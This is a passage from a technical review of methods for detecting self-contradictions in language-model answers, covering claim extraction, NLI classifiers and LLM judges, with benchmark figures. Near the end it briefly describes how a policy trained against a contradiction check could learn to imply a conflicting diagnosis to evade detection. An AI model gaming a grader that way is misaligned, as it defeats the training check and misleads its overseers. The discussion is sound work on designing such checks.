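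In samples of 50 puzzles, GPT-3.5 produced what the researchers call self-contradictory reasoning in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the dataset and prompt, and Claude 3 Opus did in 2% to 12%. But their definition is wider than a consistency check needs. It includes correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and bad reasoning followed by a correct answer, which made up a large share of the cases. For example, one model correctly decided that "his" referred to an attendant, but only because "his" is a male pronoun. That argument is poor, but no two of its claims conflict. The category is also hard to apply, since GPT-4 had an F1 of only 52.2% at detecting these cases and people reached 66.7%.

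Later studies still find that a model's reasoning can disagree with its final answer. *Beg to Differ* (2025) reports that this happened in 5% to 13% of cases overall, and more often when the answer was wrong. Among wrong answers, the rate ranged from 3% to 13% in English and from 18% to 28% in Korean. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when a model first gave in to a user's objections and changed its answer, its reasoning still supported the correct answer about half the time. With reasoning turned off in one of the models, Qwen3-32B, the figure fell to between 13% and 15%.

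Like "consistency", the label covers very different faults. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) looked at transcripts of safety evaluations, and the two faults it found most often, missing reasoning and reasoning too thin to have produced the answer, are not contradictions.

Contradictions within a model's reasoning may be a useful warning of a wrong answer. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, look for the best explanation of some evidence, and had a judge score each step of their written reasoning. Reasoning that ended in a wrong answer had more unresolved contradictions from its first steps, before the model had settled on an explanation. The researchers checked samples of the judge's verdicts by hand but did not measure its accuracy systematically.

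A consistency check that covers only the final answer will miss these cases unless the conflict appears in the answer. Including the reasoning would catch more of them, but it would also bring in ideas that the model tried and dropped. Dropped ideas do not count under the definition of contradiction given earlier, so a judge would have to recognise when the model has dropped an idea, which it often does without saying so.

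### Contradictions within one finished text

In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring what a consistency check looks for. They gave 25 models 2,415 questions about images, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off, and examined only the answers users would see. Their definition of a contradiction is close to the decision rule given earlier. The average contradiction rate was 2.74%, or about 1.6% when one very small model is excluded.

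| Model | Contradictory answers, reasoning off | Contradictory answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.87% | 34.49% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.13% | 1.45% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.66% | 0.17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.18% | 0.44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75% | 0.14% |

These figures could be too high or too low. Wang and colleagues chose prompts that tend to bring out bad answers, which raises the rates, but they counted contradictions inside leaked reasoning as leakage, which lowers them. The judge's errors are a bigger problem, since only 53.7% of its contradiction flags were correct on a separate set of 2,500 human-labelled answers. Contradictions are probably rarer in strong models' answers than in that set, so an even larger share of the flags on those models may be false.

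The table still gives a rough idea of how often models contradict themselves. The Qwen3.5-9B row is a better guide than the GPT-5.5 row to the medical studies of rubric training described earlier, because those studies used a model with 7 billion parameters. None of these rates comes from a model trained on a reward that gives credit for naming two diagnoses, and such a model could contradict itself more often.

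A model has more chances to contradict itself in a long text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model, o4-mini, to look for inconsistencies, quote both passages and explain the conflict. This check found 0.09 errors per story for GPT-5 with reasoning and 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models' stories averaged about 9,000 words. Rates across all the systems ranged from 0.11 to 3.66 errors per 10,000 words. These figures also include shifts in tone and dropped plot threads, so the rates for contradictions alone are lower.

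Li and colleagues tested their checker on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. It found 550 of them, while two professional novelists found 171. About 88% of its flags were correct, which leaves roughly 72 false flags, or 0.36 per story. That is almost as high as the total rate reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The false flag rate must have been lower on GPT-5's stories, which drew only 0.09 flags each, and some of the flags counted as false may have been real errors that nobody planted. Even so, differences of a few tenths of an error per story are hard to interpret.

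The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to a story's length. If every pair of claims carried the same risk of conflict, errors would grow with the square of the length, so counting possible pairs probably overestimates the risk in long answers. The two conflicting passages were usually far apart. For six of the seven error types that the researchers analysed by position, the average gap was 23% to 31% of the story, or more than 2,000 words in a story of 9,000. A check that compares only neighbouring paragraphs would miss many of these errors. In two open models, uncertainty about the next word was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. This suggests that the uncertainty Mündler and colleagues measured by resampling does sometimes lead to contradictions in the written text.

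A stronger judge can find contradictions between statements that are far apart, at least when the contradiction is explicit. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 120 pairs of plainly contradictory statements planted in long stories. The statements in some pairs were about 101,000 words apart, and the model found all 120 contradictions. Contradictions that models produce on their own are often less plain, so its recall on those is probably lower.

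Short tests miss contradictions that appear late. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) ran simulated stories for 20 steps and found that stopping after 10 would have missed 36.9% of the contradictions in one group of models and 56.1% in a group of frontier models. If contradictions appeared at a steady rate, stopping halfway would miss 50%, so these figures don't clearly show that contradictions become more frequent as stories go on.

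Research reports are closer to the answers that rubrics grade, but the evidence on them is less precise. In *TVIR*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 count the factual and logical contradictions in reports by nine systems and convert each count to a score out of 100. The scores ranged from 76.2 to 92.4. They rank the systems but do not give a contradiction rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.0 with web search and 76.2 inside the researchers' own report-writing system. Ma and colleagues suggest that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. Another possible cause is that their system writes each section from titles and summaries of the earlier ones, without rereading their full text. *ReportLogic* (2026) describes the kind of fault this could produce, in which numbers look reasonable individually but do not fit together across sections.

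### Why a consistent answer can still be wrong

Resampling exposes facts that a model is unsure of, but not mistakes that it makes every time, perhaps because its training text repeated a false statement or because it misreads the question the same way each time. If a model gives the wrong birth year with 99% probability, its samples will almost always agree. Mündler and colleagues also mention this limit.

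Such errors are common enough to matter. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. If five of eight samples are wrong, and four of those give 12 and one gives 15, C is 0.6. Althoubi ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model on five benchmarks, with reasoning turned on and off. The models made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, but their wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons. With the smaller model, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on multiple-choice science questions.

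Althoubi also summarises a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen samples per question and separated out the errors that all fifteen shared. A detector based on how much the samples differed in meaning scored 0.46 on those errors and 0.88 on errors where the samples disagreed, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. These results are a reason to be wary of training a model on agreement between its samples.

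Checking a single answer for contradictions gives even less protection against errors, because the model's earlier sentences influence its later ones. If it has written that Freeman was born in 1955, it will probably calculate his age from that year too. Salimi and colleagues saw similar persistence when they gave models evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and asked after each one who was responsible. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model named the same attacker every time. Only seven runs began with a wrong answer and ended with a right one, and final accuracy averaged 19.8%. Passing a consistency check should therefore not earn an answer credit for accuracy.

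## Splitting an answer into claims without losing its qualifiers

One way to find contradictions in a long answer is to split it into short claims and compare them. The method comes from fact-checking, where researchers use it to look up each claim separately. In a consistency check, the main danger is that the extractor, the model that lists the claims, will drop a qualifier. "Suitable for adults" and "not suitable for children" are compatible, but without the age groups they become "suitable" and "not suitable", a contradiction that isn't in the answer.

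### From sentences to claims

Extraction usually takes four steps, though some systems combine them. Suppose an answer about a rental contract says the tenancy starts on 1 June 2025, then adds, "It runs for a year, and the landlord cannot raise the rent during that time, which is good news."

1. A program splits the answer into sentences and keeps the neighbouring sentences as context.
2. A language model selects the parts that can be true or false. Here it drops "which is good news".
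3. The model breaks the rest into single claims, "It runs for a year" and "The landlord cannot raise the rent during that time."
4. The model rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. The second one becomes "The landlord cannot raise the rent between 1 June 2025 and 31 May 2026."

Without the fourth step, the list might contain "The landlord cannot raise the rent", which would seem to conflict with a later sentence about an increase in June 2026. Headings and the lines that introduce lists can matter as much as dates. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources". It could be advice to businesses or a report of what one company did, and only the line above the list shows which.

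The second step has to work differently in a consistency check. Fact-checkers usually skip advice because they cannot look it up, but two pieces of advice can contradict each other. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) describes a system for mental-health chatbots that extracts statements from a reply and looks for contradictions among them. Its extraction prompt leaves out instructions to the user, so a check using that prompt would miss the contradiction in an answer that recommends a drug and later advises against it. The prompt also limits the list to 15 statements, so most pairs of claims in a long answer would go unchecked. It does call for statements that might contradict others, which should help, but the extractor would have to detect the conflict before the check begins.

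The extractor also has to copy the answer's mistakes. If an answer contains two incompatible doses, the model may silently correct one and so remove the contradiction. The extraction prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) guards against this with two rules: statements may contradict one another, and the model must not alter incorrect information.

### How accurate the main methods are

If an answer is consistent and every extracted claim follows from it, the claims are consistent too. A false contradiction can therefore occur only if a claim doesn't follow from the answer or the judge comparing the claims makes a mistake. This makes the share of extracted claims that follow from the answer, which researchers call entailment, the most useful figure for predicting false contradictions. Missed contradictions depend more on coverage, the share of the answer's content that the extracted claims include.

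*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later systems. It used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to break biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about eight sentences and 35 facts. Human experts who revised the lists merged facts in 34% of cases and split them in 18%, which suggests that the model divided the text too finely more often than too coarsely. FActScore also leaves pronouns in place, which does little harm in a biography of one person but could cause confusion in an answer that compares two drugs.

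*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims and keeps modifiers such as time and place. Its extractor sees each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, along with the user's question. Three raters compared its lists with those from SAFE, which adds a rewriting step to FActScore's method, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The raters looked for lists with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, so the result is mainly evidence that VeriScore leaves out opinions and trivia, such as SAFE's claim that "3.2 is a number."

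Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, checks for ambiguity before it breaks sentences into claims. A language model looks for sentences with more than one possible meaning and decides whether readers would agree on the right one in context. If not, Claimify drops the sentence. Otherwise it rewrites the sentence, usually with inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." The researchers ran four methods with GPT-4o on answers from Microsoft Copilot.

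| Method | Claims that follow from the source | Verifiable details captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD (splits and rewrites in one prompt) | 89.1% | 92.2% |

Low coverage hurts a consistency check more than a fact-checker because a contradiction can be found only if both conflicting details are extracted. If a method misses details independently, VeriScore would extract both 31% of the time and Claimify 77%. But Claimify drops ambiguous sentences, which would add to a policy's incentive to be vague, so a consistency check should keep those sentences and mark them as unclear.

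Even at an entailment rate of 99%, a list of sixty claims has a 45% chance of including at least one that does not follow from the answer, if errors are independent. Most such claims will not conflict with anything. A bigger concern is that the model judging entailment could see the surrounding text, so it might accept "The drug is suitable" because the answer was obviously about adults. A second judge that reads the claim alone could then find that it conflicts with another claim.

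Two small manual checks indicate how often this happens. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers. Only one claim misrepresented its source, but 13 (3.2%) made sense only with the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems in 11 of 120 segments of veterinary answers (9%). In five segments the extractor had slightly changed the meaning, and in two it had left a reference such as a pronoun unresolved. The veterinary figures are probably the better guide to medical advice, which depends heavily on conditions such as age and dose.

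Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked at cases where a fact-checker judged the whole text correctly but went wrong after splitting it into claims. They found four kinds of extraction error:

- missing context, including lost links such as cause and contrast
- ambiguous wording
- too many fragments
- altered meaning

Losing a contrast is a particular problem for consistency. If an extractor splits "The drug works, but only in adults" at the "but", the first claim, "The drug works", is too broad. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for these errors and revise the list of claims. On one set of ChatGPT answers, this raised fact-checking accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's extraction method and from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's. A second pass seems to help most when the first extraction is poor.

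Language models also tend to widen the scope of scientific findings, even when they keep the main point. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) treats tense as one sign of scope, because "the drug reduced pain" describes a particular group of patients while "the drug reduces pain" applies to people in general. An extractor that changes the tense from past to present can create a conflict with a later sentence about patients the drug did not help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covered that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

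### How much context to restore

Adding context to a claim can also go too far. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, propose that a claim should identify its subject, event and conditions while adding as little as possible. Ann Jansson is the name of more than one person, for example, so a claim about the Swedish footballer should include the word "footballer". It should not include her birth date and club as well, because a fact-checker might then reject a true claim over an unrelated detail. Gunjal and Durrett express the second requirement as

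$$m^* = \underset{m \in M}{\arg\max}\; |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

where M is the set of rewrites that can stand alone and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support rewrite m. The best rewrite is the one that the most documents would support.

In practice, the two requirements conflict. Gunjal and Durrett read 25 claims about people who share a name with someone else, after three methods had rewritten them. SAFE never overloaded a claim with too much added detail, but it left 76% ambiguous. A simple prompt left 28% ambiguous and overloaded 56%. Gunjal and Durrett's method, which first asks what distinguishes the person from others of the same name, did best, with 24% ambiguous and 24% overloaded. Shared names make this a hard test. On 812 claims from ordinary ChatGPT answers, SAFE overloaded 1.7% and the simple prompt 9.6%.

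Too much context causes a different problem in a consistency check. Suppose an answer describes a stroke as ischaemic and later attributes it to bleeding. If the extractor replaces "the stroke" with "the ischaemic stroke" in every claim, then claims about scans, drugs and recovery will all conflict with the later attribution. The check will count one contradiction as several, which matters if the penalty depends on the number of conflicts. The added context should identify the subject without repeating anything the answer might contradict, and it should come from the answer or the question. Metropolitansky and Larson criticise the *Molecular Facts* method for relying on the model's own knowledge, which can introduce errors.

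They also suggest testing whether a claim is missing context by adding the context and seeing whether the fact-checker's verdict changes. About 81% of Claimify's claims passed a test based on this idea, compared with 78% to 79% for the other methods. A consistency check could apply the same idea to pairs of claims. For example, "suitable for adults" has to keep the age group if removing it would make two compatible claims contradict each other.

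Another option is to store the context separately from the claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, plus optional qualifiers. From a sentence about France's population, its extractor produces "France, has population of, 64.5 million" and attaches the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments as qualifiers. RefChecker, an older system, puts the same details in separate facts, so the figure of 64.5 million on its own would seem to contradict a total that includes the overseas departments.

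On LongFact, a set of long answers on varied topics, two judge models rated 93% and 91% of RefChecker's facts as following from the text. The figures were 97% and 96% for VeriScore and 99% and 98% for TriQua. TriQua attached at least one qualifier to 39% of its facts. The judges rated 1% to 2% of its qualifier use as harmful, but they agreed only moderately on which cases those were.

### One paragraph, extracted badly and well

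The following paragraph is about an invented migraine drug. It is consistent, but almost every sentence has a qualifier that an extractor could lose.

> Tarvexin is a suitable treatment for migraine attacks in adults. It is not suitable for children under 12. One research group reports that it also prevents attacks, but two other groups dispute this. The maximum dose is 50 mg a day. Correction: that was the limit until 2023, and it is now 25 mg.

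A careless extractor might produce this list:

1. Tarvexin is a suitable treatment for migraine attacks.
2. Tarvexin is not a suitable treatment for migraine attacks.
3. Tarvexin prevents migraine attacks.
4. Tarvexin does not prevent migraine attacks.
5. The maximum dose of Tarvexin is 50 mg a day.
6. The maximum dose of Tarvexin is 25 mg a day.

Each claim is short, clear and free of pronouns, but the list contains three contradictions, one in each consecutive pair. The first pair has lost the age groups, the second has lost the research groups, and the third has lost both the date and the correction. Claim 4 also goes beyond the text, because the other groups may only think that the evidence for prevention is weak. A judge that sees only this list will wrongly flag all three pairs, because the list lacks the details that reconcile them.

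A better extractor records each claim as a full sentence with four fields: the condition under which the claim applies, the time, the source, and the degree of commitment. Commitment can be "asserted", "hedged", "reported", "supposed" or "withdrawn".

| Claim | Condition | Time | Source | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarvexin is a suitable treatment for migraine attacks. | Adults | [Now] | The answer | Asserted |
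| Tarvexin is not a suitable treatment for migraine attacks. | Children under 12 | [Now] | The answer | Asserted |
| Tarvexin prevents migraine attacks. | None given | [Now] | One research group | Reported |
| It is doubtful that Tarvexin prevents migraine attacks. | None given | [Now] | Two other groups | Reported |
| The maximum dose of Tarvexin is 50 mg a day. | None given | [Now] | The answer | Withdrawn |
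| The maximum dose of Tarvexin was 50 mg a day. | None given | Until 2023 | The answer | Asserted |
| The maximum dose of Tarvexin is 25 mg a day. | None given | Since 2023 | The answer | Asserted |

Square brackets mark inferred values, as in Claimify. None of these records conflict under the decision rule given earlier. The first two apply to different patients, and the next two only report what others think. One of the dose limits is withdrawn in the answer, and the others apply at different times.

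The fields should not hide real contradictions either. Suppose the paragraph also included "An eight-year-old can take Tarvexin for a migraine." The conditions "aged eight" and "children under 12" are worded differently, but both cover an eight-year-old, so the judge should flag the pair. A program that only looks for identical fields would miss this conflict, so the judge has to check whether the two conditions can apply to the same case. The extractor also should not add "adults" to the dose limits just because the first sentence mentions them, or the judge might overlook a conflicting dose for a child.

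Some evidence suggests that the sentence should be kept alongside the fields. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that fact-checking accuracy fell when a system forced claims into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. Using ordinary short claims instead recovered most of the lost accuracy. An extractor that has to fill every slot may also invent a date or a condition, so "none given" should always be an option.

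Commitment is the hardest field to define. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) removes words such as "likely" before comparing answers with each other, to avoid spurious contradictions. Within a single answer, removing these words can create them, because "it may be ischaemic" and "it may be haemorrhagic" become incompatible diagnoses. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores how assertive a statement is from 0 to 1 and ranks "likely" above "probable". This score measures tone, not probability, so a judge cannot add the scores of two diagnoses to check whether they exceed 100%. A few labels and the original hedging words are probably enough to record commitment.

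Each claim should also keep the units of any numbers in it. Wang and colleagues count two figures as contradictory only if they use the same measurement convention. For example, 25 mg twice a day doesn't contradict 50 mg a day, because the daily amount is the same.

It also helps if each record quotes the passage it came from. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that extracts claims sentence by sentence during training and matches each one to its original words, so that the reward for a claim applies at that point in the answer. A consistency check could use the quotations to show the judge the original wording of both claims. In that system, the policy extracts the claims from its own answers. A separate extractor that stays fixed during training would be safer for a consistency check,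 because otherwise each update to the policy also changes the grader.

Claim records can also make rubric scores more precise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, compare an answer's claims with a list of verified facts and label each fact "consistent", "contradictory" or "missing". If an answer both states and denies a fact, that fact fits both "consistent" and "contradictory" but gets only one label. With a separate record for each claim, a grader can keep both labels.

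### Extract the claims first, or show the judge the whole answer

A developer can skip extraction and have the judge look for contradictions in the full text. This keeps every qualifier, correction and attribution in place, and no claim can be lost before the check begins. *The Warrant Gap* notes that a later step cannot restore a passage the extractor never selected.

Fact-checking experiments mostly favour checking the text whole when the checker is strong and the text is short. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims into smaller ones barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied time and cost by two to four. Liu and colleagues tested TriQua against direct checking on short claims. With a large model, TriQua's F1 score was 85.9% and direct checking's was 86.2%. With a smaller model, which still has 122 billion parameters, the scores were 83.5% and 87.6%. Among the smaller model's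 errors that were reviewed by hand, the main causes were faulty labels in the test data and TriQua being too strict, since it can reject a whole claim because of one part.

Hu and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the checker. On short claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's extraction method raised the accuracy of a weak checker from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered that of a stronger one from 80.0% to 71.1%. When the researchers lengthened the same claims by adding the sentences that came before them, extraction slightly helped the stronger checker, from 55.5% to between 55.6% and 56.5%. They explain the pattern as a trade-off in which extraction helps if

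$$A(k_d)\,(1-E) \;>\; A(k_o)\,(1-e_r)$$

Here A(k) is the checker's accuracy on text of complexity k, k_o is the complexity of the original text, and k_d is the complexity of the extracted claims. E is the combined error from extraction and from searching for evidence on every claim, and e_r is the error from a single search for the whole text. Short claims are easier to judge, but each one adds another chance of error.

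A consistency check needs no search, so e_r disappears and E is just the extraction error. That should make extraction more attractive than it is in fact-checking. But a consistency check may compare each claim with dozens of others, while a fact-checker judges it only once, so one badly extracted claim can cause several false alarms. These experiments did not test self-contradiction, so they can't show which effect is larger.

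The case for extracting claims is strongest for long answers, because a list puts statements from distant parts of the answer closer together. Extraction also separates statements that a judge might otherwise accept as a group. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a fact-checking system tended to accept a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. A judge reading a whole answer could similarly miss one false detail in a long sentence.

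When answers are a few hundred words long and the judge is capable, showing it the whole answer is the better default. Extracting claims is more useful when answers are long or the judge is small. Even then, the judge should be shown the original passages before it confirms a conflict, because the extractor may have removed the words that make the claims compatible.

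## Finding the conflicts: pair classifiers, whole-answer prompts and combinations

A grader can look for conflicts by comparing every pair of claims with a small classifier, by having a language model read the whole answer and quote the conflicting sentences, or by using a lightweight filter to choose pairs for a stronger judge. If the rubric lists the rival claims, developers can mark those items as mutually exclusive and flag any answer that gets credit for both. For answers of ordinary length, having a strong model read the whole text is the better default, but it still makes many mistakes. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol missed 31% of documents with a planted contradiction and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones.

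### Comparing every pair with a small classifier

An NLI classifier reads two sentences and returns three probabilities, for entailment, contradiction and neutral. To check an answer, the grader starts from a list of its claims and does the following:

1. It forms every pair of claims.
2. It runs the classifier on each pair in both orders, because swapping the sentences can change the result, and averages the two contradiction probabilities.
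3. It flags the answer if the highest average is above a threshold.

In symbols, the answer's score is

$$s = \max_{i<j}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{contradiction} \mid c_i, c_j) + P(\text{contradiction} \mid c_j, c_i)\big]$$

where c_i and c_j are two of its claims.

Because the score is a maximum, one wrong comparison is enough to flag a consistent answer. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs and its errors are independent, an answer with twenty compatible claims, and so 190 pairs, has an 85% chance of at least one false flag. A higher threshold lowers that risk, but the check then misses more real contradictions. The check also can't find a conflict that arises only from three claims together, because the classifier compares only two at a time.

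*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) tested a widely used classifier on sentences from synthetic legal documents. The classifier found 81.6% of the contradictions within a document, but only 37.3% of its flags were correct. It was trained on general-purpose NLI data, so it probably made the same-event assumption described earlier. That assumption would produce false flags in contracts, where many sentences share a subject and most of their words but cover different duties or deadlines.

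### Having a language model read the whole answer

A language model can search for conflicts without a list of pairs. It receives the user's question, the full answer and a definition of contradiction, such as the decision rule given earlier. It then copies out any sentences that cannot all be true, explains why, and gives a verdict. Unlike the pairwise check, this can catch a conflict among three or more claims.

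Li and colleagues built the test set CONTRADOC to measure how well models find self-contradictions in a document. It has 449 documents with contradictions and 442 without, taken from news articles, Wikipedia and stories, and they are 100 to 2,200 tokens long. To make a contradictory document, they had GPT-4 pick out statements from a consistent one, write a contradictory version of each, and reword it so that it differed by more than a word or two. A program then inserted the new sentence and kept the original in 178 of the final documents, and replaced the original in the other 271.

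The program kept an edit only if the text still read smoothly. One test allowed almost no rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Another used a small model to check that the new sentence fit plausibly between its neighbours. Two annotators then checked whether the highlighted passages conflicted, and the researchers settled the disputed cases.

GPT-4's results depended heavily on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked only for a yes or no, it flagged 8.0% of the contradictory documents and about one of the 442 clean ones. When they asked it to support a yes with quotes, it flagged 39% of the contradictory documents and 5.5% of the clean ones. They also told it that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences. Its list included the altered sentence in 70.2% of documents, compared with 16% for random picks,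 so GPT-4 could often locate a contradiction even though it usually answered no when asked whether there was one.

The paper's table gives the outcomes of the quoting prompt as shares of all 891 documents, about half of which are clean. GPT-4's false positives, listed as 2.7%, are therefore about 5.5% of the clean documents, and its true positives, listed as 19.6%, are about 39% of the contradictory ones. The paper's text wrongly describes 19.6% as the share of contradictory documents that GPT-4 found. The next table shows the converted figures.

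| Model | Contradictory documents flagged | Flagged, with the altered sentence quoted | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 35.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 16.8% | 26% |
| PaLM 2 | 82% | 33.7% | 76% |
| Llama 2 | 95% | 13.8% | 98% |

Llama 2 had the highest detection rate only because it flagged nearly everything. PaLM 2 flagged twice as many contradictory documents as GPT-4 but quoted the altered sentence slightly less often.

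People did no better than GPT-4 on this task. In a sample of 150 documents, each read by one person, the readers flagged 36% of the contradictory documents and 13% of the clean ones. GPT-4 flagged 40% and 9%. The readers may have lost track of details in the longer texts.

Li and colleagues also sorted the contradictions into eight types. The table shows how often GPT-4 located each type with the five-sentence prompt. A document can belong to more than one type. The examples are simplified from the paper.

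| Type | Example | Documents | Located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | All the donors are aged 20 to 45. / One donor is 70. | 65 | 87.7% |
| Negation | Zully donated her kidney. / Zully never donated her kidney. | 87 | 85.1% |
| Content | She gave it to a stranger. / She gave it to a close friend. | 288 | 74.7% |
| Relation | Jane and Tom are married. / Jane is Tom's sister. | 25 | 72.0% |
| Factual | The road was in New York. / The road was in California. | 54 | 66.7% |
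| Perspective | The doctor praised the project. / The doctor disliked it. | 101 | 61.4% |
| Causal | I slam the door. / The door then opens. | 36 | 55.6% |
| Emotion | The team searched anxiously. / The team searched happily. | 86 | 50.0% |

The gap between numeric and emotional contradictions is good news for medical and legal answers, where the most important conflicts are often about doses, dates and whether something is allowed. The low score for causal contradictions is more worrying, because a treatment that doesn't fit the stated diagnosis is a causal contradiction. However, that score is based on only 36 examples.

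GPT-4 found contradictions more often when the conflicting statements were farther apart. It located 89.0% of those with more than four sentences between the statements, 63.2% of those with a smaller gap, and 50.7% of those within a single sentence. Li and colleagues suspect that this reflects the types of contradiction found at each distance. Document length made no clear difference. In documents of up to 2,200 tokens, a judge apparently doesn't need a claim list to connect statements that are far apart.

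These results are an imperfect guide to real answers. GPT-4 was looking for contradictions that GPT-4 had written, which may have made them easier for it to spot. Artificial contradictions can also stand out from the surrounding text. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI-assisted peer review, human raters read 50 contradictions generated by GPT-4.1 and judged that 34% did not flow naturally, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. CONTRADOC's fluency filters should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Many of the clean documents are unmodified originals, some of which may contain contradictions of their own, so some apparent false alarms may be correct.

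### How current models do on the same documents

Liu and colleagues ran six models from 2026 on all 891 documents. Five are what the study calls decision models, which choose a verdict from a fixed list and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The sixth, GPT-6 Sol, is a general-purpose language model.

| Model | Contradictory documents missed | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
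| GPT-6 Sol | 31% | 13% |
| Perplexity Decider | 45% | 5% |
| Jev | 49% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 56% | 8% |
| Clef | 73% | 1% |
| d1 | 81% | 2% |

GPT-4 missed 61% of contradictions with the quoting prompt. GPT-6 Sol and the much cheaper Perplexity model both find many more, and the Perplexity model raises about as few false alarms as GPT-4 did. GPT-6 Sol gave only a verdict and probabilities, so it may do better with a prompt that requires quotes, as GPT-4 did.

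The Perplexity model caught 91% of the contradictions that the researchers had created by inserting a sentence, but only 32% of those created by replacing one. An inserted sentence appears alongside the statement it contradicts, whereas a replacement removes the original statement and conflicts only with what the rest of the text says or implies.

The stroke answer with two diagnoses resembles an insertion. It has to state the right diagnosis plainly to earn the points for it, and it states the rival diagnosis just as plainly. A detector that uses little compute might therefore catch most such answers early in training. But a policy that loses reward for obvious contradictions could learn to imply the second diagnosis instead, for example by recommending the treatment for it. That conflict would be more like a replacement and much harder to detect.

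Contradictions in written reasoning are also harder to find. Liu and colleagues tested the same models on 755 step-by-step solutions to reading, logic and arithmetic problems, and every model missed more than half of the contradictory ones. GPT-6 Sol missed 63%. The human labels also cover incoherent reasoning, so some of the missed solutions may not strictly contradict themselves.

Natural contradictions are a better test than planted ones, but there is less data on them. Wang and colleagues tested judges on 2,500 human-labelled answers. Hy3, a language model that saw only the text, flagged 69.8% of the answers that contained a contradiction, and 48.8% of its flags were correct. The set was deliberately difficult, because about 30% of it was answers on which three other judges had disagreed.

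### Training a detector for the task

A general-purpose model may overlook one of the two sentences and so have nothing to compare. *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, a paper from the 2025 EMNLP conference, uses reinforcement learning to train a detector to cover all the relevant sentences. In the stroke answer, a detector trained this way should consider every sentence about the cause before giving a verdict, instead of stopping after the first paragraph. This training needs examples in which the relevant sentences are known, such as documents with planted contradictions.

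Wang and colleagues trained a detector on verdicts alone. Three large models labelled 90,000 answers for contradiction and three other faults, and the researchers kept the 52,344 on which all three agreed about every fault. They used these to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. Training raised the share of its contradiction flags that were correct from 36.7% to 60.0% when it gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning. The untrained model reached 53.8% when it reasoned first, so the main benefit of training was that the detector could skip the reasoning, which saves time when checking thousands of rollouts.

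Keeping only unanimous labels probably removed many borderline cases, such as claims with an unusual qualifier. A detector trained on the rest has few examples of the answers that most need careful judgement. It may also learn the mistakes that all three models share.

### A cheap filter followed by a stronger judge

Small classifiers are fast but raise many false alarms, while strong language models are more accurate but cost more. Several systems combine the two. The one in *LegalWiz* works in four steps:

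1. For each sentence, a program finds up to five others with the most similar meaning and discards pairs below a similarity threshold.
2. An NLI classifier labels the remaining pairs. It passes on those that it calls contradictions, along with any on which its confidence is 70% or lower.
3. GPT-4o decides whether both sentences can be true, and gives a reason and a confidence score.
4. A formula combines the two verdicts.

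The formula is a weighted vote:

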